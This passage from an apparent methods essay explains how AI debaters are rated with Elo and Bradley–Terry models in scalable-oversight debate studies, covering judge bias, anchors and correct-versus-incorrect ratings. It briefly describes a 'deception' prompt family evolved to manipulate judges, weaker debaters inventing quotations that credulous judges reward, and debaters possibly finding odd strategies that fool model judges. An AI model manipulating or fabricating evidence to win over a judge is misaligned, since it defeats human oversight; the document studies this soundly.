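The part in brackets changes sign when i and j are swapped, so it can represent a cycle. On the Go programs, this model identified all three favourites correctly and gave Zen a 55% chance against the value version, compared with 42% under Elo. But it used three numbers for each of eight programs to fit only 28 pairings, so some improvement over Elo was guaranteed.

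Bertrand and colleagues use two numbers per player. When the results are transitive, one number can be read as strength, u, and the other as consistency, v:

log-odds that i beats j = v_i × v_j × (u_i − u_j)

If every v is 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. A player with a high v reliably beats weaker players and loses to stronger ones, while a player with a low v has results closer to 50% against everyone. In the three-player game, the extended model gives A the highest strength and a low v, which reproduces A's narrow wins and ranks the players correctly.

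That success isn't evidence for the model, because two numbers per player can fit any three win rates exactly, cycles included. The same problem arises with Khan and colleagues' data. Ordinary ratings use 19 free parameters to fit 40 win rates. Bertrand and colleagues' model would use 37, not counting redundant ones, and multidimensional Elo would have more parameters than there are win rates. Either of these larger models would fit the data almost perfectly but predict new results badly.

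The right test is how well a model predicts results it wasn't fitted to. Bertrand and colleagues hid 20% of the pairings, fitted each model to the rest and measured its errors on the hidden ones. When they generated results from a pure Elo game, both Elo and their own model predicted them almost perfectly. On a purely cyclic game, Elo's typical error was 28 percentage points and their model's was close to zero. On an even mixture of the two games, their basic model barely improved on Elo (18 points against 19), and only a version with four numbers per player reduced the error to about 5 points. On random noise, models with more numbers per player did worse because they fitted the noise.

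They also found that sparse data can make a game look less transitive than it is. For chess games from the website Lichess, their model's results were fully transitive only when they limited the data to pairs of players with more than 80 games against each other. For *StarCraft II*, a strategy game with a reputation for cycles, the results were still less transitive than for chess, even with only pairs who had played more than 200 games.

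For debaters, it makes sense to fit ordinary ratings first, then check the triangles and the overall fit, and try a richer model only if those checks fail and there are enough matches to hold some out. A round-robin of ten debaters has 45 matches. Ordinary ratings use nine free numbers and a model with both strength and consistency uses 17, so there are enough matches for a real test. If the richer model doesn't predict the held-out matches better, the ordinary ratings are good enough.

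### Ratings across generations

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) uses Elo ratings to evolve prompts that tell a debater how to argue. Its method, DebateQD, starts with 35 prompts in seven families, such as rationality, emotional appeal and deception, and runs every prompt on the same model. In each generation, the prompts play a Swiss tournament on *QuALITY* questions, and a least-squares fit that starts every rating at 400 turns the results into Elo ratings. DebateQD then discards the lower-rated half of each family, and a language model writes new prompts based on the survivors. As a control, one family, "Inept", keeps its worst prompts instead. After 20 generations, the ratings of the other families had risen a lot, and the rationality prompts had passed 750.

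The deception family shows that such a rise can mean little. One of its original prompts, which read only "You try to manipulate", survived unchanged for at least 15 generations, and the model didn't change either.

| Generation | "You try to manipulate" | Highest-rated other prompt in the family |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 485 | 484 |
| 5 | 586 | 623 |
| 10 | 622 | 620 |
| 15 | 628 | 645 |

The same prompt's rating rose by 142 points although its text did not change. The family's average rose by 184 points over the same period, from 448 to 632, so only about 41 points of that rise are improvement relative to this prompt. By generation 15, the other prompts were long instructions to pose as a leading authority and claim wide support. The best of them was rated 17 points above the four-word original, which corresponds to a win rate of 52% against it.

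Ratings from different generations have no common zero point, and the set of opponents changes each generation. A rating of 623 in generation 5 and one of 645 in generation 15 can be compared only through prompts that were in both, or through a chain of prompts that survived from one generation to the next.

A prompt rated in both generations gives an estimate of how far the scale moved between them. From generation 0 to generation 5, "You try to manipulate" rose by 101 points, and another original prompt, "You overemphasize things like your qualifications", rose by 72. If neither prompt changed in strength, these are two estimates of the same shift, and the 29-point difference could be due to sampling error or a lack of additivity. The generation-5 prompt rated 623 would be rated 522 on the generation-0 scale using the first estimate, or 551 using the second.

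The surviving prompts are also a biased sample, because a prompt stays in the pool by getting a good rating. Some of that rating may be luck, especially since some of Reedi and colleagues' runs used as few as three questions. Discarding half the pool leaves fewer links with each generation, and each additional link adds its own error. By generation 10, the new deception prompts had also become near-copies of each other, most of them opening with almost the same sentence. Ratings depend most on the pool when it contains near-copies like these.

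A simple way to measure progress is to enter the same few anchor prompts in every tournament, protect them from selection, and track how far other debaters' ratings rise above theirs. The anchors should cover a range of strengths, because a 95% win rate against a weak anchor gives only a rough idea of a newcomer's lead. Percentage comparisons of ratings are best avoided because they depend on the arbitrary starting rating. Reedi and colleagues report that DebateQD's average rating was 32% higher than that of a simpler method, 544 against 412. If the ratings had started at 1,400 instead of 400, the same 132-point gap would have been 9%.

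### When the reference debater disappears

A fixed anchor has to remain available for new comparisons. Khan and colleagues' zero point is Claude 2.1 with a single argument. Only its developer can run Claude 2.1, and all 20 of their debaters depend on models hosted by two companies. If a company withdraws the reference model, the old ratings are still valid for the debaters that took part, because the gaps between them are already measured, but nobody can enter a new debater against the reference.

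Other debaters from the same tournament can take over as the link between the old and new scales as long as some of them remain available. For example, a new debater can get a rating on the old scale by playing against GPT-4-Turbo at best-of-16. One match of 582 debates adds a standard error of about 14 points, on top of the uncertainty in GPT-4-Turbo's own rating. Linking through several old debaters reduces the error and shows whether the links agree. Once none of the old models is available, no new debates can connect the two scales.

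It is much better to replace the reference debater while it can still be run. The old and new reference debaters should play each other and a few common opponents on the same questions. Errors accumulate with each replacement, so if each has a standard error of 14 points, the link back to the original zero has a standard error of about 28 points after four replacements.

Models with public weights avoid most of this problem, because an experimenter can store a copy and run it years later. Reedi and colleagues ran their Qwen 2.5 debaters on their own hardware. Khan and colleagues tried Mixtral 8x7B, which also has public weights, as a debater but didn't enter it in their tournament. Including even one such model among the 20 debaters would have let later researchers rate new debaters on the same scale.

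Saved transcripts can only partly replace a hosted model, because only the opening arguments can be reused against new opponents. If the reference debater is no longer available, researchers could keep its rating at zero by using its stored openings, the questions, and a judge that someone can still run.

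## How ratings depend on the judge

Anchor debaters keep a rating scale stable as other debaters are added or removed, but only if the judge stays the same. Khan and colleagues' three model judges produced different win rates from the same transcripts. The table shows the first debater's win rate under each judge, with its lead in Elo points in brackets.

| Match | GPT-3.5-Turbo judging | Claude 2.1 judging | GPT-4-Turbo judging |
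|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 with sixteen critiques v GPT-3.5-Turbo, single argument | 70.5% (151) | 78.7% (227) | 86.5% (323) |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-32 v GPT-3.5-Turbo, best-of-8 | 69.6% (144) | 74.7% (188) | 81.9% (262) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, best-of-16 v GPT-3.5-Turbo, single argument | 64.3% (102) | 72.8% (171) | 77.4% (214) |
| Claude 2.1, best-of-4 v Claude 2.1, single argument | 54.9% (34) | 58.5% (60) | 59.9% (70) |
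| GPT-3.5-Turbo, best-of-16 v Claude 2.1, single argument | 52.7% (19) | 49.7% (−2) | 42.3% (−54) |

In the first four matches, the judges agree on the winner but disagree about the margin. In the last match, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo pick different winners. A rating therefore depends on the judge as well as the debater, so a lead of 151 points means little unless the judge is named.

### Why some judges spread the ratings out

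Suppose a judge forms an impression of how strong each side's case is, with some error, and picks the side that seems stronger. A judge with small errors nearly always picks the better debater, while one with large errors is closer to tossing a coin. If the error in the comparison follows a logistic curve, the Bradley–Terry model needs only one extra number per judge:

log-odds that judge J sides with i over j = β_J × (s_i − s_j)

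The debaters' scores, s_i and s_j, are the same for every judge, while the multiplier β_J is larger for judges with smaller errors. Doubling every score and halving every multiplier leaves the predictions unchanged, so one judge's multiplier has to be fixed at 1, just as one debater's rating is fixed at zero.

We can estimate the multipliers by converting each published win rate into a lead, plotting one judge's leads against another's, and fitting a line through zero. With GPT-4-Turbo's multiplier set to 1, the 30 matches in the first three rounds give about 0.74 for Claude 2.1 and 0.50 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The match in the table's top row is from the fourth round, so we can use it as a check. The lead was 323 points with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, so we would expect 238 with Claude 2.1 and 160 with GPT-3.5-Turbo. The actual leads were 227 and 151.

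A 100-point gap on GPT-4-Turbo's scale corresponds to about 50 points on GPT-3.5-Turbo's. Two studies with different judges could therefore report very different gaps between the same two debaters, even if both ran their tournaments perfectly.

Errors of judgement can also compress the scale if the judge reads most debates well and guesses on the rest. If it guesses on 40% of them, even a perfect debater wins only 80%, which caps its lead at 241 points, while the multiplier model sets no cap. The two explanations predict similar win rates for matches as lopsided as those in this tournament, so the data can't separate them. They would differ for a very strong debater, whose lead over weak opponents would stop growing under a judge that guesses.

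The spread of ratings measures how consistently a judge responds to differences between debaters, whatever those differences are. In this tournament, a wide spread probably indicates a good judge, since GPT-4-Turbo also had the highest judge accuracy at every level of debater skill. But a judge that always picked the longer argument would produce an even wider spread, because the most verbose debater would win almost every debate.

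### Judges that pick different winners

A multiplier can shrink a lead but can't reverse it, yet GPT-3.5-Turbo picked a different winner from GPT-4-Turbo in five of the first 30 matches, and Claude 2.1 did so in one. Most of these matches were nearly even, so chance probably explains some of the reversals.

GPT-3.5-Turbo tends to favour critique debaters more than GPT-4-Turbo does. Fifteen of the 30 matches set a critique debater against one that didn't use critiques. In ten of these, GPT-3.5-Turbo's compressed scale could explain the difference between the two judges. In the other five, the win rate under GPT-3.5-Turbo was either on the opposite side of 50% from the win rate under GPT-4-Turbo or further from 50% on the same side. All five shifts favoured the critique debater.

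The final rankings also depended on the judge. Claude 2.1 at best-of-16 came 4th with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, 7th with Claude 2.1 and 8th with GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo at best-of-4 with eight critiques came 8th, 5th and 4th with those judges, respectively.

Khan and colleagues suspect the preference model is the cause. GPT-4-Turbo chose the arguments for every best-of-N debater, so those arguments suited its preferences, and another judge may prefer different ones. Length is another possible cause, because critique debaters wrote longer arguments. Win rates alone can't separate the two explanations, but comparing verdicts in transcripts where both sides wrote about the same number of words could.

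The preference model also complicates the multipliers. GPT-4-Turbo may spread the ratings out because it judges well, or because most debaters had been tuned to its preferences and differed mainly in the amount of tuning. Only one match in the tournament paired two single-argument debaters, which involve no selection. Claude 2.1 won 41.8% of those debates against GPT-4-Turbo when GPT-4-Turbo judged, 39.3% when Claude 2.1 judged and 42.2% when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged. These win rates show no compression towards 50%, whereas a multiplier of 0.5 would predict about 46% with GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge. One match with a standard error of two percentage points is weak evidence, but it is a reason to include more unoptimised debaters in a tournament with several judges.

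In a separate experiment, Khan and colleagues replaced the preference model with GPT-4-Base, the version of GPT-4 without instruction training, and kept GPT-4-Turbo as judge. Judge accuracy was lower and increased less clearly with debater skill. They plotted these results against the original tournament's ratings, although changing the preference model may have changed how persuasive the debaters were.

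Kenton and colleagues' study has a similar overlap, because Gemini 1.5 Pro both selected the best of its own four arguments and judged the debates used for the ratings. Best-of-4 selection raised its rating but did not significantly raise judge accuracy. We would expect this if the selection had partly matched the judge's preferences, but also if there had been a small real gain in skill. The best way to separate these explanations is to rate best-of-N debaters with a judge from another company that had no part in choosing their arguments.

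### Length, position and false quotations

Khan and colleagues measured the effect of argument length with a Swiss tournament of six debaters. They entered Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo three times each, with instructions to write arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words. GPT-4-Turbo judged all 291 questions. Ratings rose noticeably with the word target, even though the models were the same.

Some of that rise may be legitimate, because a debater with 300 words can quote more of the story. In a survey of the human judges, 56% said that longer arguments were easier to judge and 38% saw no difference. But the team also found that model judges favoured longer arguments even when they were worse. Where a word limit still leaves some variation, the fit can include a length term:

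log-odds that i beats j = s_i − s_j + λ × (words written by i − words written by j)

The coefficient λ is estimated from variation in length between individual debates. If a debater writes more because it has found more evidence, the length term overcorrects by removing part of its skill from its rating. Reporting the ratings with and without the term shows how much they depend on it.

Position bias is harder to remove completely. Judging every debate in both orders prevents the bias from favouring either debater, but the bias still shrinks the gaps between ratings. Suppose a careful judge would side with A in 80% of debates, which gives A a lead of 241 Elo points. Another judge decides 70% of debates as the careful judge would, and in the other 30% picks whichever answer comes first. Over both orders, each debater wins half of that 30%, so A's win rate falls to 71% and its lead to 156 points.

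Position bias probably accounts for some of GPT-3.5-Turbo's narrow range of ratings, because it had the largest position bias of any judge Khan and colleagues tested. They suggest that weaker models resort to guessing. GPT-4-Turbo's bias in debates was about as small as that of human judges. GPT-4-Base always predicted answer A when the team tried to use it to measure confidence. Kenton and colleagues found that judges often showed more position bias in debates than in the other protocols they tested, so a judge with little bias on ordinary questions may still be biased in debates.

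Ratings depend on the judge's prompt as well as the judge model. With Khan and colleagues' first prompts, the judge gave quotations marked as unverified as much weight as verified ones. They tested this on 150 questions by altering finished transcripts, for example by relabelling one side's verified quotations as unverified, and accuracy hardly changed. After they rewrote the prompt with explicit instructions about quotations, accuracy was high when they relabelled the incorrect side's quotations and low when they relabelled the correct side's.

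That change would also affect ratings, because weaker debaters used more invented quotations. A credulous judge rewards a model for inventing evidence, and a strict one penalises it. Anyone who changes the judge's prompt halfway through a project should rejudge the old transcripts before comparing ratings.

The effect of additional rounds also depends on the judge. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell significantly after two rounds, while GPT-4-Turbo's stayed high up to six. A weak judge might therefore produce quite different ratings from the first round than from the whole transcript.

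### Favouring the judge's own family

A language model may prefer its own text or text from related models. Kenton and colleagues noticed that their two Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5, the only one of the five debaters that Google hadn't made, lower than its general ability would suggest. They speculated that the judges preferred debaters from their own family.

Both judges also came from Google. GPT-3.5's low rating could mean that Gemini judges dislike its style or that it argued badly, and another Gemini judge's verdicts can't settle which. Gemini 1.0 Pro rated Gemma 7B, a small Google model, relatively higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro did. This might reflect a preference for Google's models, but a weaker judge whose ratings were less spread out would also place the weakest debaters closer to the rest.

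Separating skill from family preference takes judges from at least two families, each judging debaters from both. The model then needs one more term:

log-odds that judge J sides with i over j = β_J × (s_i − s_j) + h × (f_i − f_j)

where f is 1 for a debater from the judge's family and 0 otherwise, and h is the size of the preference. Suppose a Gemini debater leads a GPT debater by 60 points with a Gemini judge and by 10 points with a GPT judge. If the judges are equally discerning and equally biased, the real lead is 35 points and each judge adds 25 for its own family.

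A small 2024 replication on school maths problems used seven debaters from the Claude, GPT and Llama families, and four judges, two of them GPT models and two Llama models. The GPT-3.5-Turbo judge sided most often with the GPT-3.5-Turbo debater, and the Llama 2 7B judge sided most often with Llama 2 13B. Both GPT judges ranked Llama 2 7B last, but neither Llama judge did.

These results suggest some family preference, but the experiment used only 100 questions, and the Llama judges may have been too weak to notice bad arguments. But a weak judge should give all the debaters similar ratings, so it is harder to explain why two of the judges gave the highest rating to a model much weaker than GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

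Khan and colleagues' tournament showed no clear sign that judges favored debaters from their own model family. As a judge, Claude 2.1 ranked its own best-of-16 version three places lower than GPT-4-Turbo did. In the match between the single-argument versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo, the Claude judge was also slightly harder on Claude than the GPT-4-Turbo judge was. This second difference is within the margin of error, but a strong family preference would have pushed it the other way.

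Related models could also have the opposite effect. *When does debate help a weak judge*, a study using code and logic problems, raises the possibility that a critic from the judge's own family misses the same errors as the judge. Such a debater would fail to point out the mistakes the judge needed help with, and might win less often than an equally capable debater from another family. The study proposed this idea without having tested it. If both effects exist, a value of h near zero could mean that they cancel out.

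### People as judges

There is very little direct evidence on whether a model judge's ratings match the ones people would produce, which is the most important question about such a judge. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human judgements but did not compute ratings from them.

In one study, people judged self-play debates by three debaters with well-separated ratings: GPT-4-Turbo at best-of-16 (141), Claude 2.1 at best-of-4 (79) and GPT-3.5-Turbo at best-of-16 (−60). People were clearly less accurate with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo than with GPT-4-Turbo. But the results for the two weaker debaters were very similar, even though the 139-point gap between them was more than twice the 62-point gap between GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1. The study concluded that human judges would rank the debaters differently from model judges.

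This is a reasonable suspicion, but the experiment measured judge accuracy, while the ratings come from cross-play wins. Two debaters can lead judges to the right answer equally often even if one would regularly beat the other. The experiment was also small. If its 519 judgements split evenly between the two weaker debaters and between debate and consultancy, each combination had about 130. The difference between two accuracies near 80% would then have a standard error of about five percentage points, so the true difference could easily be ten points.

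The model judges also disagree about the gap between Claude 2.1 at best-of-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo at best-of-16. Both debaters played the single-argument Claude 2.1, so we can compare their leads over it. The leads differed by 124 points with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, 62 with Claude 2.1, and only 15 with GPT-3.5-Turbo. People who saw little difference between the two debaters would be in line with GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weakest model judge, which casts some doubt on the assumption that the strongest model is the best substitute for a person.

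After publication, members of the team said in an online discussion that they had also run their GPT-4 judge on older transcripts of debates between people. It agreed with the human judges much more often on debates than on consultancies. That is encouraging, but some of the extra agreement is expected because both people and models judge debates more accurately. In the team's main experiment, people judged debates with 88% accuracy and models with 76%, so they would agree on 70% of debates if their mistakes were unrelated. In consultancy, where their accuracies were 78% and 54%, they would agree on only 52%. To show that people and models find the same arguments persuasive, we'd need to know how often they make the same mistakes, or which debater they favour in cross-play.

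Another limitation of the older transcripts, which the team acknowledged, is that the debaters didn't know a language model would judge them. The team said they wouldn't be surprised if human debaters who did know found strange strategies that broke the link between persuasiveness and judge accuracy. A model trained against a model judge could find such strategies too.

Rating debaters with human judges is expensive but possible. A person can't judge a story twice without remembering it, and the filtered data contained only 200 questions on different stories, so 21 judges could give at most 4,200 verdicts. A round-robin of six debaters with 200 verdicts per match would take 3,000, and each lead would have a standard error of about 25 points. The team paid for over a thousand hours of judging at $35 an hour, and 3,000 verdicts would cost roughly $16,000 in wages. That many verdicts could show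 whether human and model judges rank six well-spaced debaters in the same order, but could not separate close ones.

Human judges have their own preferences. *This House Debates AI* reports 100 Oxford-style debates between Llama 3.1 405B and 20 experienced human debaters, with five people rating each debate. The model generally scored higher than the humans on clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same on convincingness, evidence and originality. It won 51.2% of its debates and ranked 6th of 21 debaters by average quality score. Its better presentation seems to have won it few extra debates but would have helped it in a ranking based on quality scores, so scores and win rates aren't interchangeable even with the same raters.

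*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) provides a cheaper way to compare a model judge with people, using more than 600 debate speeches that several people have already rated. It uses kappa, which measures how often two raters give the same rating, corrected for chance, and Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly they rank the speeches. Ranking matters more for debate ratings, because a judge that scores every speech one point too high still picks the same winners. The benchmark can't replace cross-play with human judges, since a judge that rates single speeches well may still be poor at following a rebuttal.

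### One judge, several judges or a panel

The simplest choice is a single judge. It is cheap, its scale is consistent, and the ratings clearly measure how well each debater persuades that judge. It suits an experiment that trains debaters against the same judge. But the ratings include all of the judge's biases, which can't be detected from the results alone.

A single fit can also use all the win rates from several judges. This reduces the influence of any one judge, but without multipliers it produces a compromise between their scales. For example, averaging the three judges' win rates puts Claude 2.1 with sixteen critiques 226 points ahead of the single-argument GPT-3.5-Turbo. That lead is almost the same as with Claude 2.1 as the only judge, but 97 points smaller than with GPT-4-Turbo and 75 points larger than with GPT-3.5-Turbo.

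Khan and colleagues describe the rating of −60 for GPT-3.5-Turbo at best-of-16 as applying across all their model judges, but it looks like a rating based on GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts alone. Those verdicts put this debater between 43 and 73 points below the reference debater, depending on the chain of matches used, while averaging the three judges' win rates puts it only about 10 to 25 points below. It is therefore best not to treat the published ratings of 141, 79 and −60 as a consensus between judges.

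Adding a multiplier for each judge is a better way to pool. For 20 debaters and three judges, the options use different numbers of free parameters to fit the 120 win rates:

| Fit | Free parameters |
|---|---|
| One rating per debater, the same for all judges | 19 |
| One rating per debater, plus a multiplier per judge | 21 |
| Separate ratings for every judge | 57 |

The likelihood-ratio test described earlier can compare the 57-parameter fit with the 21-parameter one. If the 57-parameter fit is much better, the judges disagree about who is better and not just by how much, and a single ranking hides that disagreement. All three judges read the same transcripts, so the p-value should come from a simulation that resamples whole questions.

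A panel combines its judges' verdicts before fitting, usually by majority vote. This is useful if the judges make different mistakes, for example because they come from different companies. It also changes the rating scale. In the match just described, three judges with win rates of 70.5%, 78.7% and 86.5% would give a majority win rate of 89% if their errors were independent, a lead of 355 points. If they mostly failed on the same debates, the lead would be closer to the middle judge's 227 points. Panel ratings are therefore comparable only with other ratings from the same panel.

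Repeated votes from one judge have a similar effect. Khan and colleagues found that three votes from GPT-4-Turbo at a higher temperature raised judge accuracy by four percentage points, and that further votes added nothing. If each vote independently favoured A with probability 70%, a majority of three would favour A 78% of the time, and A's rating lead would rise from 147 to 224 points. The real increase will be smaller because the votes are far from independent, as some debates are easy and others always mislead the judge. Voting also does not correct a bias that every vote shares.

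For most experiments, it is safest to publish separate ratings for each judge, along with a pooled fit if the multipliers describe the differences between judges well. Readers can then see immediately whether a ranking depends on the judge. Adding a judge takes little extra compute. Rejudging all 40 of Khan and colleagues' matches in both orders takes 46,560 calls to the new judge, less than a third of the calls needed to write a single match between two best-of-16 debaters. If the transcripts are saved, researchers can also add judges that didn't exist when the debates took place.

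## Separate ratings for arguing the correct and the incorrect answer

An aggregate rating averages over a debater's two assignments, so it doesn't show how often the debater wins from each side. Suppose two debaters each win half their debates. The first wins most of its debates when arguing the correct answer and few when arguing the incorrect one, while the second wins equally often from either side. Debates between copies of the first will usually lead the judge to the correct answer, but debates between copies of the second will do so only about half the time. An experimenter with an answer key can distinguish the two by fitting each debater separate ratings for arguing the correct and the incorrect answer.

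### One debater, two players

The method treats each debater as two players, one that always defends the correct answer and one that always defends the incorrect answer. Every debate then has one player of each kind. When debater i has the correct answer and debater j has the incorrect one, the Bradley–Terry model becomes

log-odds that the correct side wins = C_i − I_j

where C_i is i's correct rating and I_j is j's incorrect rating. On the Elo scale, C_i − I_j is the correct side's lead in points.

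The ratings are fitted as before, except that each debater now counts as two players. Khan and colleagues fitted 40 ratings to 80 win rates from their 40 matches, two per match, one for each assignment of the answers. In the logistic regression described earlier, the +1 now goes in the correct-side column of the debater arguing the correct answer, and the −1 goes in the incorrect-side column of its opponent. The outcome is 1 if the correct side won.

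The model is easier to interpret after a change of variables. Let a debater's skill be S = (C + I)/2, and let its correct-answer advantage be A = C − I. Then C = S + A/2 and I = S − A/2, and the model becomes

log-odds that the correct side wins = (S_i − S_j) + (A_i + A_j)/2

The correct side's lead is therefore the skill gap between the debaters plus the average of their advantages. If every debater had the same advantage, this would be the home-field model described earlier, with arguing the correct answer equivalent to playing at home.

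### What the matches can determine

As with aggregate ratings, the experimenter has to choose a zero point. It is safer to set the reference debater's skill to zero, which puts its two ratings at equal distances above and below zero, than to set both ratings to zero. The second choice would force that debater's advantage to be zero and distort the other debaters' advantages.

A less obvious limit concerns who played whom. Take three invented debaters, X, Y and Z, whose skills are 100, 50 and 0 and whose advantages are 250, 200 and 120. With no sampling error, their matches would give these results, with the correct side's lead in Elo points in brackets:

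| Match | First debater has the correct answer | Second debater has the correct answer | Sum of the leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| X v Y | X wins 83.0% (275) | Y wins 73.3% (175) | 450 |
| X v Z | X wins 83.8% (285) | Z wins 62.0% (85) | 370 |
| Y v Z | Y wins 77.0% (210) | Z wins 65.3% (110) | 320 |

The skill gap is half the difference between the two leads in the same row, which puts X 50 points above Y. The sum of the two leads is the sum of the two debaters' advantages, which is 450 points for X and Y. Their match doesn't determine how those points are split, so X could have 250 and Y 200, or X could have 400 and Y 50.

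The other two matches make it possible to calculate X's advantage. Adding the sums for X's two matches gives 820, which counts X's advantage twice and Y's and Z's once each. Subtracting the 320 from the match between Y and Z leaves 500, which is twice X's advantage, so X's advantage is 250.

This works because the three matches form a loop with an odd number of debaters. A loop of four wouldn't work, because we could raise the advantages of alternate debaters by 50 points and lower the others by 50 without changing any prediction. The same problem would affect a tournament in which strong debaters only met weak ones. We could measure every skill gap and the average advantage, but we couldn't tell whether strong debaters have larger advantages than weak ones, which is usually what we want to know. Khan and colleagues' tournament contains nine loops of three debaters, so it avoids this problem.

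The advantages are also harder to measure than the skill gaps. If each assignment has 291 questions and the correct side wins about 76% of the time, a single triangle gives each advantage a standard error of about 29 points. Other matches reduce that error. A debater's match against itself measures its advantage directly, with a standard error of about 20 points for 400 questions, but researchers usually reserve self-play for checking the ratings.

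Before comparing advantages, it is useful to test whether they differ at all. For 20 debaters, a model with one shared advantage has 20 free parameters, and a model with separate advantages has 39. If the shared advantage is adequate, the likelihood-ratio statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with 19 degrees of freedom, so a value above 30.1 is significant at the 5% level. Because questions are repeated, a permutation or bootstrap version is safer, as with the earlier tests.

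### Predicting judge accuracy

When a debater faces a copy of itself, the skill gap is zero and the correct side's lead is C_i − I_i. The correct-answer advantage is therefore the model's prediction of judge accuracy:

judge accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−A_i/400))

Khan and colleagues' strongest debaters led model judges to the correct answer 75.6% of the time, which gives the debater arguing the correct answer an advantage of about 196 Elo points. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time, an advantage of about 346 points. An advantage of zero means the judge does no better than chance, however skilled the debaters are.

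The cross-play tournament contains no self-play, so this forecast is for a kind of match that was not used to fit the ratings. Comparing the forecast with measured accuracy is a stricter test than checking whether accuracy rises with rating, because ratings could correlate perfectly with accuracy and still predict 65% where the judge reaches 76%.

The forecast can fail if two copies of a model argue differently from two different models, for example because both copies find the same quotations. It can also fail if the questions used for self-play are easier or harder than those used for cross-play.

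Variation in difficulty within one question set seems to matter less. Arnesen and colleagues divided their questions according to whether the initial version of their debater chose to defend the correct answer. On the 66% of questions where it did, judges picked the correct answer 82.5% of the time, an advantage of 269 points. On the others, they picked it 65.7% of the time, an advantage of 113 points. A single advantage per debater doesn't capture this difference. But if we mix the two kinds of question in those proportions, the fitted advantage is 209 points when a debater faces one that is 200 points weaker, and 208 points in self-play.

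### Why aggregate ratings shrink

Averaging win rates over debates with the correct and the incorrect answer makes debaters look closer in skill than they are. Suppose A has a 100-point skill lead over B and the correct side has a 200-point advantage. When A argues the correct answer, it leads by 300 points and wins 84.9% of debates. When A argues the incorrect answer, it trails by 100 points and wins 36.0%. Its average win rate is 60.4%, which corresponds to an Elo lead of 74 points.

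This happens because the win-rate curve flattens near its ends, so when the correct answer already wins most debates, extra skill changes few results on either side. The table shows how a 100-point skill lead appears after averaging.

| Correct-answer advantage | Judge accuracy in self-play | Apparent lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100 |
| 100 | 64% | 92 |
| 200 | 76% | 74 |
| 300 | 85% | 52 |
| 400 | 91% | 34 |

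For small leads, the apparent lead is roughly the true lead multiplied by 4p(1 − p), where p is the judge's accuracy. Large leads shrink a little less. For example, the Claude 2.1 debater with sixteen critiques had an apparent lead of 323 points over the single-argument GPT-3.5-Turbo. If the correct side had a 200-point advantage in that match, the true lead was about 400 points.

Shrinkage never reverses the result of a match, because the advantage helps both debaters equally over the two assignments, but it does change the size of the lead. In the invented example, X leads Y by 50 points of skill and Y leads Z by 50, but the averaged win rates give leads of 34 and 41. The lead shrinks more between X and Y, the two debaters with the larger advantages.

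If stronger debaters have a larger advantage when arguing the correct answer, aggregate ratings crowd them together at the top of the scale. A plot of advantage against aggregate rating will then curve upwards even if the advantage rises linearly with skill. Comparisons between tasks have the same problem. Kenton and colleagues found that the truth was especially easy to defend on tasks without a hidden article, where debaters' aggregate ratings were closer together. Some of that crowding would appear even if the skill gaps were the same with and without a hidden article.

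Using S = (C + I)/2 as the measure of skill avoids the problem but requires an answer key. When a key exists, drawing the plot both ways is a sensible check. Readers can't do this from Khan and colleagues' printed tables of match results, which give only win rates averaged over the two assignments. Publishing the win rate for each assignment would take one extra column per judge.

Arnesen and colleagues' ratings don't shrink in this way, because averaging the judge's confidence produces a winner even when the correct side wins both debates. But their rating gaps describe pairs of debates, so the gaps are larger than those based on single verdicts.

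### The first results

The question of whether more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate predates the two-rating model. Ansh Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* described using reinforcement learning to train Claude for single-turn debates on *QuALITY* questions.

Later papers describe the update's results differently. Arnesen and colleagues say the training failed to produce significant gains in judge accuracy. Kenton and colleagues call the work promising and group it with Khan and colleagues' study as having found a stronger link between debater skill and accuracy than their own. Both descriptions could be fair, since the update covered both trained debaters and debaters strengthened only at inference time, as with best-of-N. The update is best read as an early progress report, and the later studies provide more evidence.

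### Debates about a hidden story

Khan and colleagues plotted correct and incorrect ratings for all 20 of their debaters. Debaters were more persuasive when they had the correct answer, and this advantage grew with aggregate rating. If the advantage rises by b points for every point of skill, the correct rating rises by 1 + b/2 points and the incorrect rating by 1 − b/2. When b is between 0 and 2, stronger debaters are therefore better at defending both correct and incorrect answers, but their correct rating rises faster.

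Accuracy on the separate self-play questions also rose with aggregate rating, whether the judge was GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo.

Khan and colleagues describe this as weak evidence for the original proposal, which concerns debaters that play optimally, and their debaters were far from optimal. When human judges picked the wrong answer, the most common cause was that the debater arguing for the correct answer had chosen its quotations badly.

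In consultancy, where a single model argues for one answer, accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. This contrasts with debate, but part of the trend follows from arithmetic. A consultant argues for the correct answer half the time, so a judge it persuades more than half the time must sometimes be wrong. If the consultant's win rate W is above 50%, accuracy can't exceed 150% − W. Arnesen and colleagues report that the judge in Khan and colleagues' study agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, which would limit accuracy to less than 60%.

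A consultant that persuades the judge nearly every time must bring the judge's accuracy close to 50%. Debate has no such limit, because one of the two debaters always argues for the correct answer, and a debater's win rate in cross-play doesn't limit the judge's accuracy in self-play. The upward trend in debate is therefore an empirical finding.

### Other kinds of task

Kenton and colleagues found a positive advantage for all five of their debaters. On tasks with a hidden article, the advantage seemed to grow slightly with aggregate rating, and judges were also more accurate with stronger debaters. On the other text tasks, which included maths, logic and general knowledge, the advantage showed no clear trend and judge accuracy differed little between debaters. Where accuracy did rise, the increase was smaller and less consistent than in Khan and colleagues' study.

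This experiment could hardly have detected a trend in the advantage, so it doesn't establish that the effect disappears when the judge can see everything the debaters can. Its 512 sampled debates cover 20 pairings of one debater on the correct side with a different one on the incorrect side, or about 26 debates each. The five datasets without an article account for about 320 of these debates, or 16 per pairing.

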